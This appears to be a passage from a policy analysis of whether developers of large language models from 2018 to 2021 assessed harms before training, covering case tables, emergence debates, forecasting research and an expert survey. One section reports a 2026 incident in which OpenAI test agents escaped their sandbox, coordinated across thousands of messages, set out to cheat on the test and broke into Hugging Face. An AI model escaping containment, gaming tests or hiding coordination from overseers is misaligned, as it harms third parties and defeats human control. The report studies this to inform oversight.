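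The exact date of the licence matters less than the date of the data, because a licence affects only what people may do with a finished model. The licence is also harder to enforce than OpenAI's rules for GPT-3. BigScience could threaten legal action if it learned of a violation, but it could not monitor people who had downloaded the weights.

BLOOM's model card describes the model's text as "hardly distinguishable from text written by humans". Two years earlier, OpenAI's researchers had called the same ability in GPT-3 a concerning milestone. BigScience listed it as something the model could do, and gave the weights to anyone who accepted the licence.

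### What the preparation left alone

BigScience's early work changed what BLOOM learned and the terms on which people could use it. The decision to train a large language model was less open to change, because the project existed to release one. A working group that concluded nobody should build BLOOM would have been arguing to end BigScience and give up its computing time.

The participants did have a risk-based argument for going ahead. Le Scao and colleagues saw "substantial social dangers" in letting companies develop this technology alone, because a company's technical choices can affect society much as regulations do, without any public consultation. They wrote that EleutherAI had been the only non-corporate developer outside China. On this view, the risk lay largely in who controlled large models, and another model with more open control would reduce it. This is a reasonable answer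 to the concentration of power, but it does less about misuse, since an open model gives fraudsters the same access as researchers.

The BLOOM paper also makes criticisms that apply to BLOOM itself. It states that making models larger had worsened the problems with how people develop and use them. It shares Bender and colleagues' concern about emissions and adds that published estimates were probably too low. BLOOM's own emissions may have been fairly low because it was trained in France, where most electricity is nuclear, but that location came with the grant.

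BigScience's team also complains that large models cost too much for most researchers to develop, test or use routinely. Releasing BLOOM's weights only partly solved this problem. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 350 gigabytes, so loading them takes five 80-gigabyte GPUs. A smaller model would have been easier for those researchers to use. The team also acknowledges that, although BigScience aimed to be geographically diverse, more of its participants came from the United States than from any other country.

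## What the cases have in common and where they differ

BigScience prepared for longer than most developers but still trained a model almost exactly the size of GPT-3. The table compares that model, BLOOM, with twelve others. "No public record" means that the developer's papers, announcements and published staff interviews don't describe any examination of the risks, though someone may still have made one. The table leaves out Switch-C and the Chinese, Korean and Israeli models because outsiders know too little about how their developers assessed them.

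| Model | What set its size | Examined before training | Examined before release | What changed as a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Comparison with GPT-1, and a test of the effect of size | No public record | No public record | Nothing known |
| GPT-2 | An experiment in scaling up GPT-1 | No public record | Misuse, detection, bias | Release in four stages |
| Megatron-LM | A demonstration of software for splitting layers | No public record | No public record | Unclear: Nvidia kept the weights, for disputed reasons |
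| T5 | The pursuit of top test scores | No public record | No public record | Nothing known |
| DialoGPT | GPT-2's model sizes | Offensive training text | Toxic replies | Filtered text, no decoder |
| Meena | Memory on Google's chips | Offensive training text | Safety and bias | Filtered text, no release |
| Turing-NLG | Expected gains from size | No public record | Text-generation risks, according to someone at OpenAI | Private demonstration only |
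| GPT-3 | Scaling law and a new supercomputer | Amodei's lead-time argument | Misuse, bias, energy use | A bigger model; rules for API users |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Trend towards larger models | Expected bias, with no record of weighing it | Bias | Advice against using it unaltered |
| Gopher | No stated reason for 280 billion parameters | Effect of text filters on dialects | Toxicity, bias, energy use | Choice of text filters |
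| LaMDA | Link between size and quality | No public record | Unsafe replies, false claims, energy use | Safety training, search system |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Donated computing | Misuse and catastrophe | The same written argument | Nothing known |
| BLOOM | Public grant, probably GPT-3's example | Ethics, law, sources of text | Terms of use | Languages, documentation, licence |

No developer of these 13 models is on record as having made one smaller because of a possible harm. When developers considered harms before training, they mostly examined the training text. The only arguments directly about whether to build a large model came from people at OpenAI and EleutherAI who wanted to build one. If Hao's account is right, OpenAI made GPT-3 bigger partly because of an argument about risk, and no other model in the table had its size affected by one.

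The table is biased because it lists only models that somebody trained. A developer that weighed the risks and decided against a training run would have left no model and probably no paper.

### Why the developers behaved differently

Hardware explains the models' sizes better than the developers' beliefs about risk do. Meena filled the memory of its chips, and BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B depended on machines that other people paid for. The suppliers of computing were therefore well placed to ask about harm before a training run, but none is on record as requiring an assessment.

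Commercial interest mainly affected what companies shared. Nvidia and Google's cloud business gained when other people trained models, so they gave away code or chip time. OpenAI gained from keeping its weights private and charging for access. But EleutherAI and BigScience had nothing to sell and still aimed for a model like GPT-3, so the profit motive can't fully explain why developers built such large models. The developers' purposes explain more than profit does. EleutherAI and some researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted large models for safety research, so their worries about AI became a reason to build them.

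Policy staff made the biggest difference to what developers examined before release. OpenAI employed people to study misuse and published far more about it in 2019 than any other developer. Google had an ethics team too, but its leaders wrote their best-known warning about large models in a separate paper. Such staff are evidently not enough if they work apart from the people training the models.

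Fear of bad publicity probably explains why Google released T5 but withheld the smaller Meena. However, publicity is hard to separate from other factors, because OpenAI had policy staff, a lot of press attention and a need for income all at once, and 13 cases are too few to show which mattered most.

### How rarely influential papers mentioned harm

We can infer little about a developer from a paper that doesn't mention harm if almost no papers mentioned it. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper. They labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the qualities that the papers presented as desirable, such as accuracy or speed. They started with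 a list of ethical principles and user rights from earlier work and added labels as they found new values.

They also rated each paper on a four-step scale, from no mention of possible harm to a discussion that adds to what people know about it. Two people rated 40 per cent of the papers. Their agreement on this scale was substantial, with a kappa of 0.79, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

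Of the 100 papers, 98 did not mention any possible harm, one mentioned harm without discussing it, and one discussed it. Even papers on identifying people in images or swapping their faces left it out. Few papers justified their work by its benefits to society. Of the 100, 68 mentioned no social need, while 96 presented performance as a merit.

Birhane and colleagues found that 84 papers valued efficiency, but only 15 per cent of those valued low resource use. Researchers usually presented efficiency as a way to handle bigger models or datasets. Microsoft likewise used its memory-saving technique, ZeRO, to train a bigger model, Turing-NLG.

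The sample consists of influential papers, so its percentages do not describe machine learning as a whole. Half the papers are from 2008 and 2009, and none is as recent as GPT-3. The researchers could also have missed a warning in the middle of a paper. Still, the result suggests that Google's BERT paper was typical in not discussing harm and that OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 were exceptional. Machine learning researchers wrote what they thought reviewers would reward, which evidently did not include a discussion of harm.

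### What happened when a conference required it

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering good and bad consequences for society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10 per cent of the papers effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". The median statement was 138 words long. By a crude count of synonyms, authors used words meaning "positive" 4.6 times per statement and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times.

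OpenAI's statement for GPT-3 was the longest, at 4,337 words. Ashurst and colleagues note that some of that paper's authors had mainly contributed analysis of its ethical implications. Most teams had no such contributors. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements in random order and grouped what they found by theme. Bias came up in 24 per cent, privacy in 19 per cent and the environment in 10 per cent. Only 6 per cent discussed effects on the media, such as misinformation.

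Some authors denied that their work could do harm. Others argued that it added too little risk to matter, and one team wrote that its work was unlikely to help people misuse technology "already available to anyone". A developer could make the same argument each time it enlarged an existing language model.

The requirement shows that researchers will write about harm if a conference requires them to, but they wrote these statements after doing the research. By November 2020, when the accepted papers were online, OpenAI had been offering GPT-3 to customers for about five months, and rejecting the GPT-3 paper would not have reversed that release.

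Shevlane identifies four weaknesses in the statements and the ethics reviews that accompanied them:

- **They judge one paper at a time.** Many risks come from methods that build up over decades. The standard algorithm for training neural networks dates from a 1986 paper, and no statement written then could have predicted its uses.
- **Authors avoid upsetting reviewers.** An academic whom Shevlane calls Khal said that people stick to uncontroversial topics such as climate change and unemployment. The authors of one paper submitted to another conference, ICLR, had warned that future AI might escape human control. After a reviewer asked for something more specific to their paper, they deleted the warning and wrote that they could foresee no negative social impact.
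- **Rejection is too harsh to use often.** NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020 and one in 2021. It gave the GPT-3 paper a Best Paper award. In 2021 it accepted eight of the nine papers that ethics reviewers found most problematic, after the authors had rewritten them.
- **Researchers can't see or control how people use a published method.** They have to imagine the harm, whereas OpenAI could monitor what its customers did with GPT-3.

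The first weakness matters more for the paper on scaling laws than for a paper like OpenAI's on GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper describes a single expensive model that readers can assess as a product, while the scaling laws paper has no particular application but shows every laboratory how to spend a larger budget.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist on which authors reported whether they had discussed possible negative effects. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit, though the conference allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements.

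### Whether there was a race

The growth in model size looks like a race, in which developers speed up because they fear that someone else will get ahead. The largest dense model grew about 350-fold between GPT-2 in February 2019 and Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021. OpenAI's staff also feared competition. They hurried to announce GPT-2 after reading Google's blog post about generating long articles, and Cameron called their lead at the time of GPT-3 "tiny". The fear was reasonable, since Google had already used about a third as much compute on Meena as OpenAI used on GPT-3, according to later figures from Patterson and colleagues.

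Hao, however, concludes in *Empire of AI* that nobody other than OpenAI put unlimited money into scaling before ChatGPT. She reports that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean urged Google's researchers to pool their computing for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, asked for similar resources, but their leaders weren't interested. The big Chinese companies treated large language models as one more research project.

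Both accounts can be true, because a model of GPT-3's size was affordable for a large company. Training it took about 3.5 million chip-hours, or $7 million at an assumed $2 an hour. That is less than 1 per cent of what Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. Companies could therefore make their models a hundred times bigger without the kind of commitment Hao has in mind.

The word "race" suits OpenAI better than Google or DeepMind. Google kept Meena from the public and DeepMind said nothing about Gopher for a year, which companies rushing to market would not do. This secrecy also made it hard for OpenAI to know how close its rivals were, so OpenAI's leaders could feel they were in a race even if Google's and DeepMind's did not.

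### Whether someone else would have scaled anyway

Many other developers soon had models similar to GPT-3, a fact that people can cite in defense of the decision to build it. But several of those developers were responding to GPT-3, so their models are poor evidence of what would have happened without it. EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3, and by Hao's account, GPT-3 led DeepMind to spend more on language models.

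Models from before GPT-3 are better evidence. The largest dense model grew from 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to 17 billion in February 2020. If that pace had continued, the time needed to reach 175 billion would have been

$$12 \times \frac{\ln(175/17)}{\ln(17/1.5)} \approx 11.5 \text{ months}$$

That gives a date of January 2021, about eight months after OpenAI described GPT-3. The calculation is crude and may underestimate the gap, because OpenAI helped set the earlier pace by publishing GPT-2. It suggests that somebody else would probably have built such a model within a year or two, but OpenAI made it happen sooner.

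The claim is much weaker for the billions of dollars companies spent later. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China would have received $1 billion without explaining what the technology would look like and what it would be good for. Hao attributes OpenAI's ability to raise such sums to its wealthy founders, its unusual ideology and Altman's skill at fundraising.

Which developer trained the first model of GPT-3's size also matters. If Google had, it might not have released the model, just as it did not release Meena. Other developers could still have learned from a paper about the model, but they would not have seen customers paying for it.

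### What developers could have known in advance

What people had already written down before each training run is a fairer test of these decisions than anything that happened after ChatGPT.

By that standard, OpenAI could have foreseen most of the harms it discussed in the GPT-3 paper. It had warned about mass-produced deceptive text in February 2019. Strubell and colleagues published their energy estimates later that year. In its final report on GPT-2, in November 2019, OpenAI described stereotypes in the model's output and predicted that text from larger models would be harder to detect. By March 2021, well before BigScience began training BLOOM, Bender and colleagues had added warnings about leaks of personal information and misplaced trust in fluent text.

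Documents from the time were less reliable about what the models would be able to do. Nobody could have predicted GPT-3's jump in arithmetic from the scaling law. OpenAI also expected people to use GPT-2 widely to produce fake text, but by November 2019 it had found no sign of this. OpenAI built CLIP to classify images, but Shevlane describes how people outside the company unexpectedly used it as part of a system for generating them. OpenAI took this into account when deciding whether to release larger versions.

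Some harms were foreseeable but received little attention because they weren't new. For example, language models can help a government search and sort intercepted messages. GPT-2 was at most slightly better than BERT at such tasks, so withholding it would have done little to prevent surveillance, and OpenAI's announcement focused on generated text instead. As Shevlane points out, looking only for new capabilities leaves some of a model's risks out of the discussion. If every developer does this, no one is held accountable for a danger that grows a little with each model.

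## Arguments for and against requiring an assessment before training

Between 2018 and 2021, developers could decide for themselves whether to examine possible harms before training, and most left no sign that they did. A government, a funder or a chip supplier could instead require them to. Anyone planning a large training run would then have to describe what could go wrong and give someone the power to change or stop the run in response. This is much less restrictive than a ban on large models, and several common objections are actually to a ban or to keeping finished models private.

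### What a developer can't take back

No one can take back a method after others have read it, or model weights after others have downloaded them. Connor Leahy made this complaint about the GPT-3 paper, and Alexis, the Berkeley student, made it about open models.

However, a developer can train a model and study it before deciding whether to publish anything, as DeepMind did with Gopher, so this argument mostly supports an assessment before publication. It supports one before training only to the extent that secrets get out, which sometimes happens. Weights can leak, and researchers take what they know to their next employer, as Geoffrey Irving did when he brought his memo on scaling from OpenAI to DeepMind.

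The cost of retraining is a separate reason to assess a model before training it. OpenAI decided not to retrain GPT-3 to fix a known bug because of the cost. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to examine harms before committing to their plans. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, expected developers to keep building and deploying such models for profit, scientific interest and prestige, even though the harm was hard to foresee.

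Google kept LaMDA from the public after a training run larger than GPT-3's, so a large training run does not always lead to release. But Google had a profitable search business, while OpenAI needed income. The pressure to deploy is probably greatest at companies that depend on the new model for their income, and that pressure should grow as training runs get more expensive.

### Choosing the text while it is still cheap to change

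A developer can easily change the training text before a run, but afterwards it has to retrain the model or try to correct its behaviour. In DeepMind's tests, the choice of text seemed to affect toxicity more than model size did, which strengthens the case for looking at the data first.

Until recently, assessing a dataset before training mostly meant searching the text for slurs or private details. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a less visible problem, in which fine-tuning a model on examples with one narrow flaw can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. They had an AI system read a dataset and estimate, before training, how likely each kind of failure was. To score these forecasts, they wrote more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure.

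Leading models did poorly when Chen and colleagues asked them directly for a forecast. The researchers' own method found harmful examples that a classifier built on a leading model had missed. When they removed such examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on a multiple-choice test of their behaviour, but it was unclear whether they behaved better in open conversation. The researchers conclude that forecasts are not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of data. Their experiments also concern fine-tuning on example answers, a much smaller job than the first round of training on hundreds of gigabytes of text.

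DeepMind's researchers preferred to correct most problems after training, and LaMDA's safety training shows that this can work. But a developer can test both its filters and later corrections on a small model first.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The models of 2018 to 2021 only produced text, so they could hardly harm outsiders before somebody used them. By 2026 developers were building agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. In July of that year, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models. One of the two models involved was unreleased, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*.

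OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their capabilities. The agents were supposed to work separately. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate and hack Hugging Face* that about 1,200 of them instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. They had set out to cheat on the test.

A release assessment could not have prevented the breach, because such an assessment consists of this kind of testing. The breach is therefore the best evidence that some examination has to come earlier.

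Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, told SC Media that the incident had more to do with infrastructure and controls than with models "going rogue". On that view, OpenAI needed a better-sealed test environment, and deliberating over whether to train the model would not have helped. He may well be right about the cause, but an assessment before training can also cover where and how the developer will test the model, and whether the test environment will contain a model more capable than the last one. Improvements to that environment are easier to demand before the model is ready to test.

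According to Shivam, OpenAI's investigation found that agents had begun leaving notes for one another during training runs in May, about two months before the breach. A forecast written before training would probably not have included this behavior, but someone checking the agents during training could have noticed it.

### Why average error says little about particular skills

Probably the most serious objection to requiring an assessment before training is that it can't cover abilities nobody can predict. Ganguli and colleagues explained this difficulty well but didn't draw that conclusion. They worked at Anthropic, and several, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, had worked on GPT-3.

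A model's loss is an average over many kinds of text. Any one skill matters for only a tiny part of it, so the skill can change abruptly while the average falls smoothly. The researchers compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a particular day.

GPT-3's jump in arithmetic is one of their examples. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8 per cent and the full model got 80 per cent. Some of Google's models for writing computer programs improved similarly. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem hardly changed over a hundredfold increase in model size, then rose from 6 to 13 per cent when Google roughly doubled the size from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

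Ganguli and colleagues thought developers were encouraged to scale up because they could predict the overall gain but could not identify the particular dangers until someone had paid for the training run.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper lists dozens of examples and the model size at which each first appeared. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to score better than chance on the MMLU exams, while Gopher began to recognise toxic comments at about 7 billion. These sizes are not fixed, because better training text can bring out an ability in a smaller model.

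Even experts can misjudge why a model fails. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and the same general design as GPT-3, and it did better than chance. The people who knew GPT-3 best had apparently blamed its design for a problem that greater scale could fix.

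### The dispute over sudden abilities

Some of this suddenness comes from how researchers mark the tests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, pointed out that most claims of emergence relied on all-or-nothing scores. Suppose an answer consists of $L$ tokens and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is

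$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

A model that gets each token right with probability $p$ gets a five-token answer entirely right 3 per cent of the time when $p = 0.5$, 33 per cent when $p = 0.8$, and 77 per cent when $p = 0.95$. A steady improvement in $p$ can therefore look like a skill that appears suddenly.

The researchers tested this on GPT-3 models with multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by counting wrong tokens instead of marking each answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also added test questions, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on a hundred questions. On the larger tests, even the smallest models did better than chance.

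Many claims of emergence came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of those claims were based on two all-or-nothing scores. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when the researchers switched to a score that reflects the probability the model gives each option.

GPT-3's results on three-digit addition only partly fit this explanation. If a correct sum needs three independent digits, the published scores imply that accuracy per digit rose from under 22 per cent below 6 billion parameters to 43 per cent at 13 billion and 93 per cent at 175 billion. That rise is less dramatic than the one from 1 to 80 per cent for whole sums, but the third figure would still have been hard to predict from the first two.

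Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. He was more careful in the paper, which states that large models may still have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully refuted the idea of emergence. Wei's group had already found that loss improved steadily on six supposedly emergent tasks, but they could not use this to predict when a model would start giving correct answers.

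Both groups make valid points for assessing risk. A computer program with one broken line may not run at all, so complete success is often what matters, and models can reach it quickly. But a developer may be able to predict this by breaking a task into parts and testing small models on many examples. OpenAI could have done this for arithmetic before training the full GPT-3, but not for a skill that nobody thought to test.

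### What forecasters could do by 2026

Finer scoring does not always make results on multiple-choice tests predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of models and twelve sets of tests. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* had earlier suggested that the right score would make such results predictable.

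They followed the calculation from a model's raw output to its mark. It starts with the probability of the correct answer among everything the model might write. Multiple-choice scoring then compares this only with the other options on offer:

$$p_{\text{choices}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_{\text{options}} p(\text{option})}$$

A larger model might, for example, double the probability it gives the correct answer from 2 to 4 per cent, but raise the probability of one wrong answer from 1 to 5 per cent. It would then pick the wrong answer even though the correct one had become more likely. To forecast the model's test score, a researcher therefore has to predict the probabilities of all the wrong options as well as the correct one.

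On one set of science questions, the raw score had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90 per cent of the questions. Comparing the score with the other answer options reduced that share to 40 per cent. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

Later studies confirm that forecasts of performance on particular tasks often fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published data and found that performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports more encouragingly that a model's loss corresponds to its abilities even when developers change its size or design, as long as the training text stays the same. But developers usually change the text, and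 a risk assessment may give them a reason to do so.

Forecasts are more reliable when the increase in scale is small. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one method uses only small models to predict whether an ability will have appeared in a model trained with up to four times as much compute. OpenAI used over a hundred times as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, so it would have needed four fourfold steps, with three intermediate models. DeepMind's roughly fiftyfold jump from its second-largest model to Gopher would have needed three steps. The smaller steps that some of Amodei's colleagues preferred would therefore have made forecasting easier.

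Researchers have begun to forecast harmful behaviour as well as test scores. The review describes work on predicting whether a model will memorise a particular passage, which matters directly for protecting private information. The forecasters base their predictions on smaller models or on the target model partway through training, and compare ways of using a fixed forecasting budget. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) covers behaviour too rare to appear in an ordinary test, such as help with dangerous chemistry. Its method estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour and extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities. This is useful before release, when a model is about to go from thousands of test prompts to a huge number of users, but the method can only be used once there is a model to test.

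*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the science of evaluating advanced models "nascent" and notes that people often discover unexpected abilities after deployment. So nobody could give a regulator a complete list of a model's future abilities. The regulator could still ask for a forecast of named abilities, a statement of how uncertain the forecast is, and a limit on how far the developer will scale before reassessing. Developers can assess harms such as energy use, leaks of private text and stereotypes in the data without forecasting new abilities.

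### Checks while the model is training

An assessment before training is a single forecast based on small models and plans. During training, a developer can test saved copies of the model itself. OpenAI's staff saw GPT-2's first worrying samples at this stage. A developer can respond to a forecast by choosing a smaller model or different data, but once training is under way, it can only stop or change the rest of the run.

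Checks can also warn that an ability is about to appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports predicting when a language model will develop induction heads, small mechanisms that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. The method uses an earlier change inside the network to forecast a range of times for each training run. To measure false alarms, the researchers also trained models in ways that prevented induction heads from appearing. The method passed a blind test whose criteria were fixed in advance. This was an easy case, because an induction head is much easier to define than an ability to deceive or to break into computers.

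The people doing the checks need time and some independence from what they are checking. After the Hugging Face breach, two people from the research non-profit METR and a contractor from Redwood Research produced *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could not read so much material themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected them, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). A rule that required checks during training would have the same weakness if it left too few people to carry them out.

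Frequent testing can be slow, too. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that a large study of whether a model helps people do harm can take months, while developers update their models from week to week. It proposes estimating the extra harmful ability, $U$, from cheaper test scores $B_1$ to $B_n$:

$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

Researchers would work out the weights $\beta$ from full studies of older models, then run new human trials only as spot checks or when the estimate passed a preset limit. This would save a lot of time if new models resembled old ones, but the estimate would be least reliable when assessors most needed it, for a model that could do something new.

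### What an assessment has to detect to be worth its cost

A simple calculation shows when a requirement pays off. All the numbers here are invented. A developer plans a $10 million training run. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model will cause $500 million of harm that somebody could avoid by changing the plan. An assessment costs $1 million. If the danger is real, it has a chance $d$ of detecting it. If not, it raises a false alarm 20 per cent of the time, and responding to a false alarm costs $10 million in delay. The developer acts on any alarm with probability $a$. In millions of dollars, the expected net benefit is

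$$a\,(0.05 \times d \times 500 \;-\; 0.95 \times 0.20 \times 10) - 1$$

| Invented case | Detects a real danger ($d$) | Developer acts ($a$) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful forecast | 40% | 50% | +$3.05 million |
| Weak forecast | 10% | 50% | −$0.70 million |
| Nobody can change the run | 40% | 0% | −$1.00 million |
| Check halfway through training | 40% | 25% | +$1.00 million |

With these numbers, the forecast is worth paying for only if it detects at least about 16 per cent of real dangers. Below that, the fee and the false alarms cost more than the harm avoided. If nobody can act on the result, the forecast isn't worth paying for at any detection rate.

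The last row assumes that a check halfway through training detects danger as well as the useful forecast does, but that the developer is half as likely to act on it because it has already spent $5 million. The row also subtracts the money wasted when a real danger stops the run. Because this rarely happens, it averages only $25,000, far less than the loss from the developer's reluctance to stop.

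The result depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the possible harm is $5 billion, even the weak forecast is worth more than $10 million. Supporters can therefore justify a requirement by assuming a large enough disaster, and opponents can reject it by assuming that forecasts detect nothing. The calculation also leaves out the benefits an abandoned model would have had, and it treats harm to outsiders as a loss to the developer. But the developer pays for the assessment while other people suffer most of the harm, which is a reason to require an assessment instead of relying on the developer's self-interest.

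### Uses that nobody has chosen yet

DeepMind's researchers argued that what counts as safe depends on how people use a model. Ganguli and colleagues give good evidence for this from AI Dungeon, whose makers adapted GPT-3 for fantasy stories. Players could steer it to any subject, so a narrow product gave them access to nearly everything the model could do. Ganguli and colleagues also tried using language models to predict whether people arrested in Florida would reoffend. They opposed any such use, and chose it to show how a harmful ability can develop without anyone intending it.

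An assessor can't list every use of a model, but Bender and colleagues pointed out that an assessor can still examine the most likely ones. A release assessment is the better tool where harm depends on later choices, such as who gets access, which is an argument for having assessments both before training and before release.

### Small developers and foreign rivals

Requiring an assessment before training might strengthen the companies that the rule is meant to restrain. BigScience saw a danger in leaving large models to a few wealthy firms, so its participants would have had reason to worry about a rule that only those firms could afford to follow. EleutherAI's volunteers, for example, could not have paid for a million-dollar study, which would be a minor expense for Microsoft.

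Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the rule only to very large training runs. A limit of 10²³ FLOP, for example, would have covered GPT-3, Gopher and BLOOM but not GPT-2. Such limits are crude, since this one would have exempted Huawei's PanGu-α, which had more parameters than GPT-3. BLOOM's public funders could also have paid for its assessment, and small developers could share much of the work, such as tests for leaked personal details.

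The objection about rivals is harder to answer. If a rule delays only the developers who obey it, those who don't may take the lead. Amodei argued for building GPT-3 quickly on the assumption that someone less careful would otherwise build such a model first. Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media that abilities like those in the Hugging Face breach could become widely available within months and that regulation alone would not stop this.

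A law at least binds every developer in a country, which removes the fear of losing to a domestic competitor. Foreign developers remain a problem, and a longer delay makes it worse. OpenAI thought it led by about a year with GPT-3, so a few weeks of assessment would have used up little of that lead, but a long suspension would have used up all of it. Some rivals also cooperate without a law, as Hugging Face and AI21 did over GPT-2.

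### False alarms and defensive research

OpenAI expected people to misuse GPT-2 and found little sign of it. Critics can fairly say that a similar fear, raised before training, might have stopped a harmless model from being trained. But OpenAI learned by looking for evidence that it had overestimated some of the danger, so the episode is a poor argument against assessment. It better supports requiring assessors to state what they expect to happen, and letting a training run go ahead when evidence of danger is weak.

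False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, wrote afterwards that she was not sure there would be another warning "before it's too late", Mother Jones reports. Her fear may also prove excessive, but it followed an actual break-in, whereas OpenAI had little more than sample texts to go on in February 2019.

EleutherAI and Rowan Zellers of the Grover team both argued that people working on defences and safety need access to models. An assessment before training doesn't prevent a developer from sharing the trained model with researchers, and could recommend doing so. It conflicts with their argument only if it stops a training run. Defenders then have no model to study, but attackers can't misuse it either, and a smaller model may serve the defenders nearly as well. EleutherAI would disagree in the case of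 abilities that appear only at large scale.

### A survey of experts in 2023

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts what laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. They invited 92 people from these laboratories, from universities and from civil society, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Those who agreed to be named included Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2, and Toby Shevlane, by then at Google DeepMind.

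Survey respondents rated their agreement with up to 50 statements, including that laboratories should conduct a risk assessment before training powerful models. Of the 51 respondents, 48 agreed with that statement, 40 of them strongly, and three disagreed.

| What laboratories should do | Agreed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 50 of 51 | 1.90 |
| Assess risks before training | 48 of 51 | 1.65 |
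| Pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous abilities | 47 of 51 | 1.61 |
| Increase training compute only gradually | 41 of 51 | 1.16 |
| Register large training runs with a government body | 40 of 51 | 1.06 |

Support was lower for statements that came closer to limiting or reporting the training itself. Respondents who worked at laboratories gave assessment before training an average score of 1.56, compared with 1.73 among both academics and people in civil society. They gave registering training runs with a government 0.87, compared with 1.64 among academics. These differences were not statistically significant. The results provide little evidence that large firms want such rules to keep out competitors, but the respondents were speaking for themselves, not their employers.

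The survey reflects the views of specialists in the field more than those of experts in general. Schuett and colleagues chose people they considered leaders in the field, probably favouring those they knew, and people who liked the subject may have been more likely to reply. About half the respondents, 25, worked at laboratories, and the paper gives the size of each of the other two groups as 13 in one place and 11 in another. The sample included few specialists in nuclear or aviation safety, who have long experience of assessing machines before they are built.

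The statement was easy to agree with because it did not specify who should carry out the assessment, how long it could take or what result should stop a run. Respondents spent a median of 11 minutes on the whole survey and gave no reasons for their answers. The researchers acknowledged that more specific proposals would probably have received less support. They also asked what laboratories should do, not what a law should require them to do.

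In a workshop during the survey, 21 participants discussed obstacles to good practice. They mentioned the race between laboratories, the lack of agreed tests, and the fear that a written record of known risks could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. That fear gives a company a reason not to write an assessment down, or not to publish it. Schuett and colleagues found public accounts of how laboratories assessed models before deployment, but none of assessments before training.

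## What laws and company policies now require before training

Nearly all the experts surveyed in 2023 thought that laboratories should assess risks before training a powerful model. By early October 2026 three American states had passed laws on the largest models, but none requires this assessment. European Union law comes closer, because some of its duties begin while a model is still in training. Companies have made promises about training in their own policies, and Anthropic has since weakened one of the most important.

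### California's attempt to start before training

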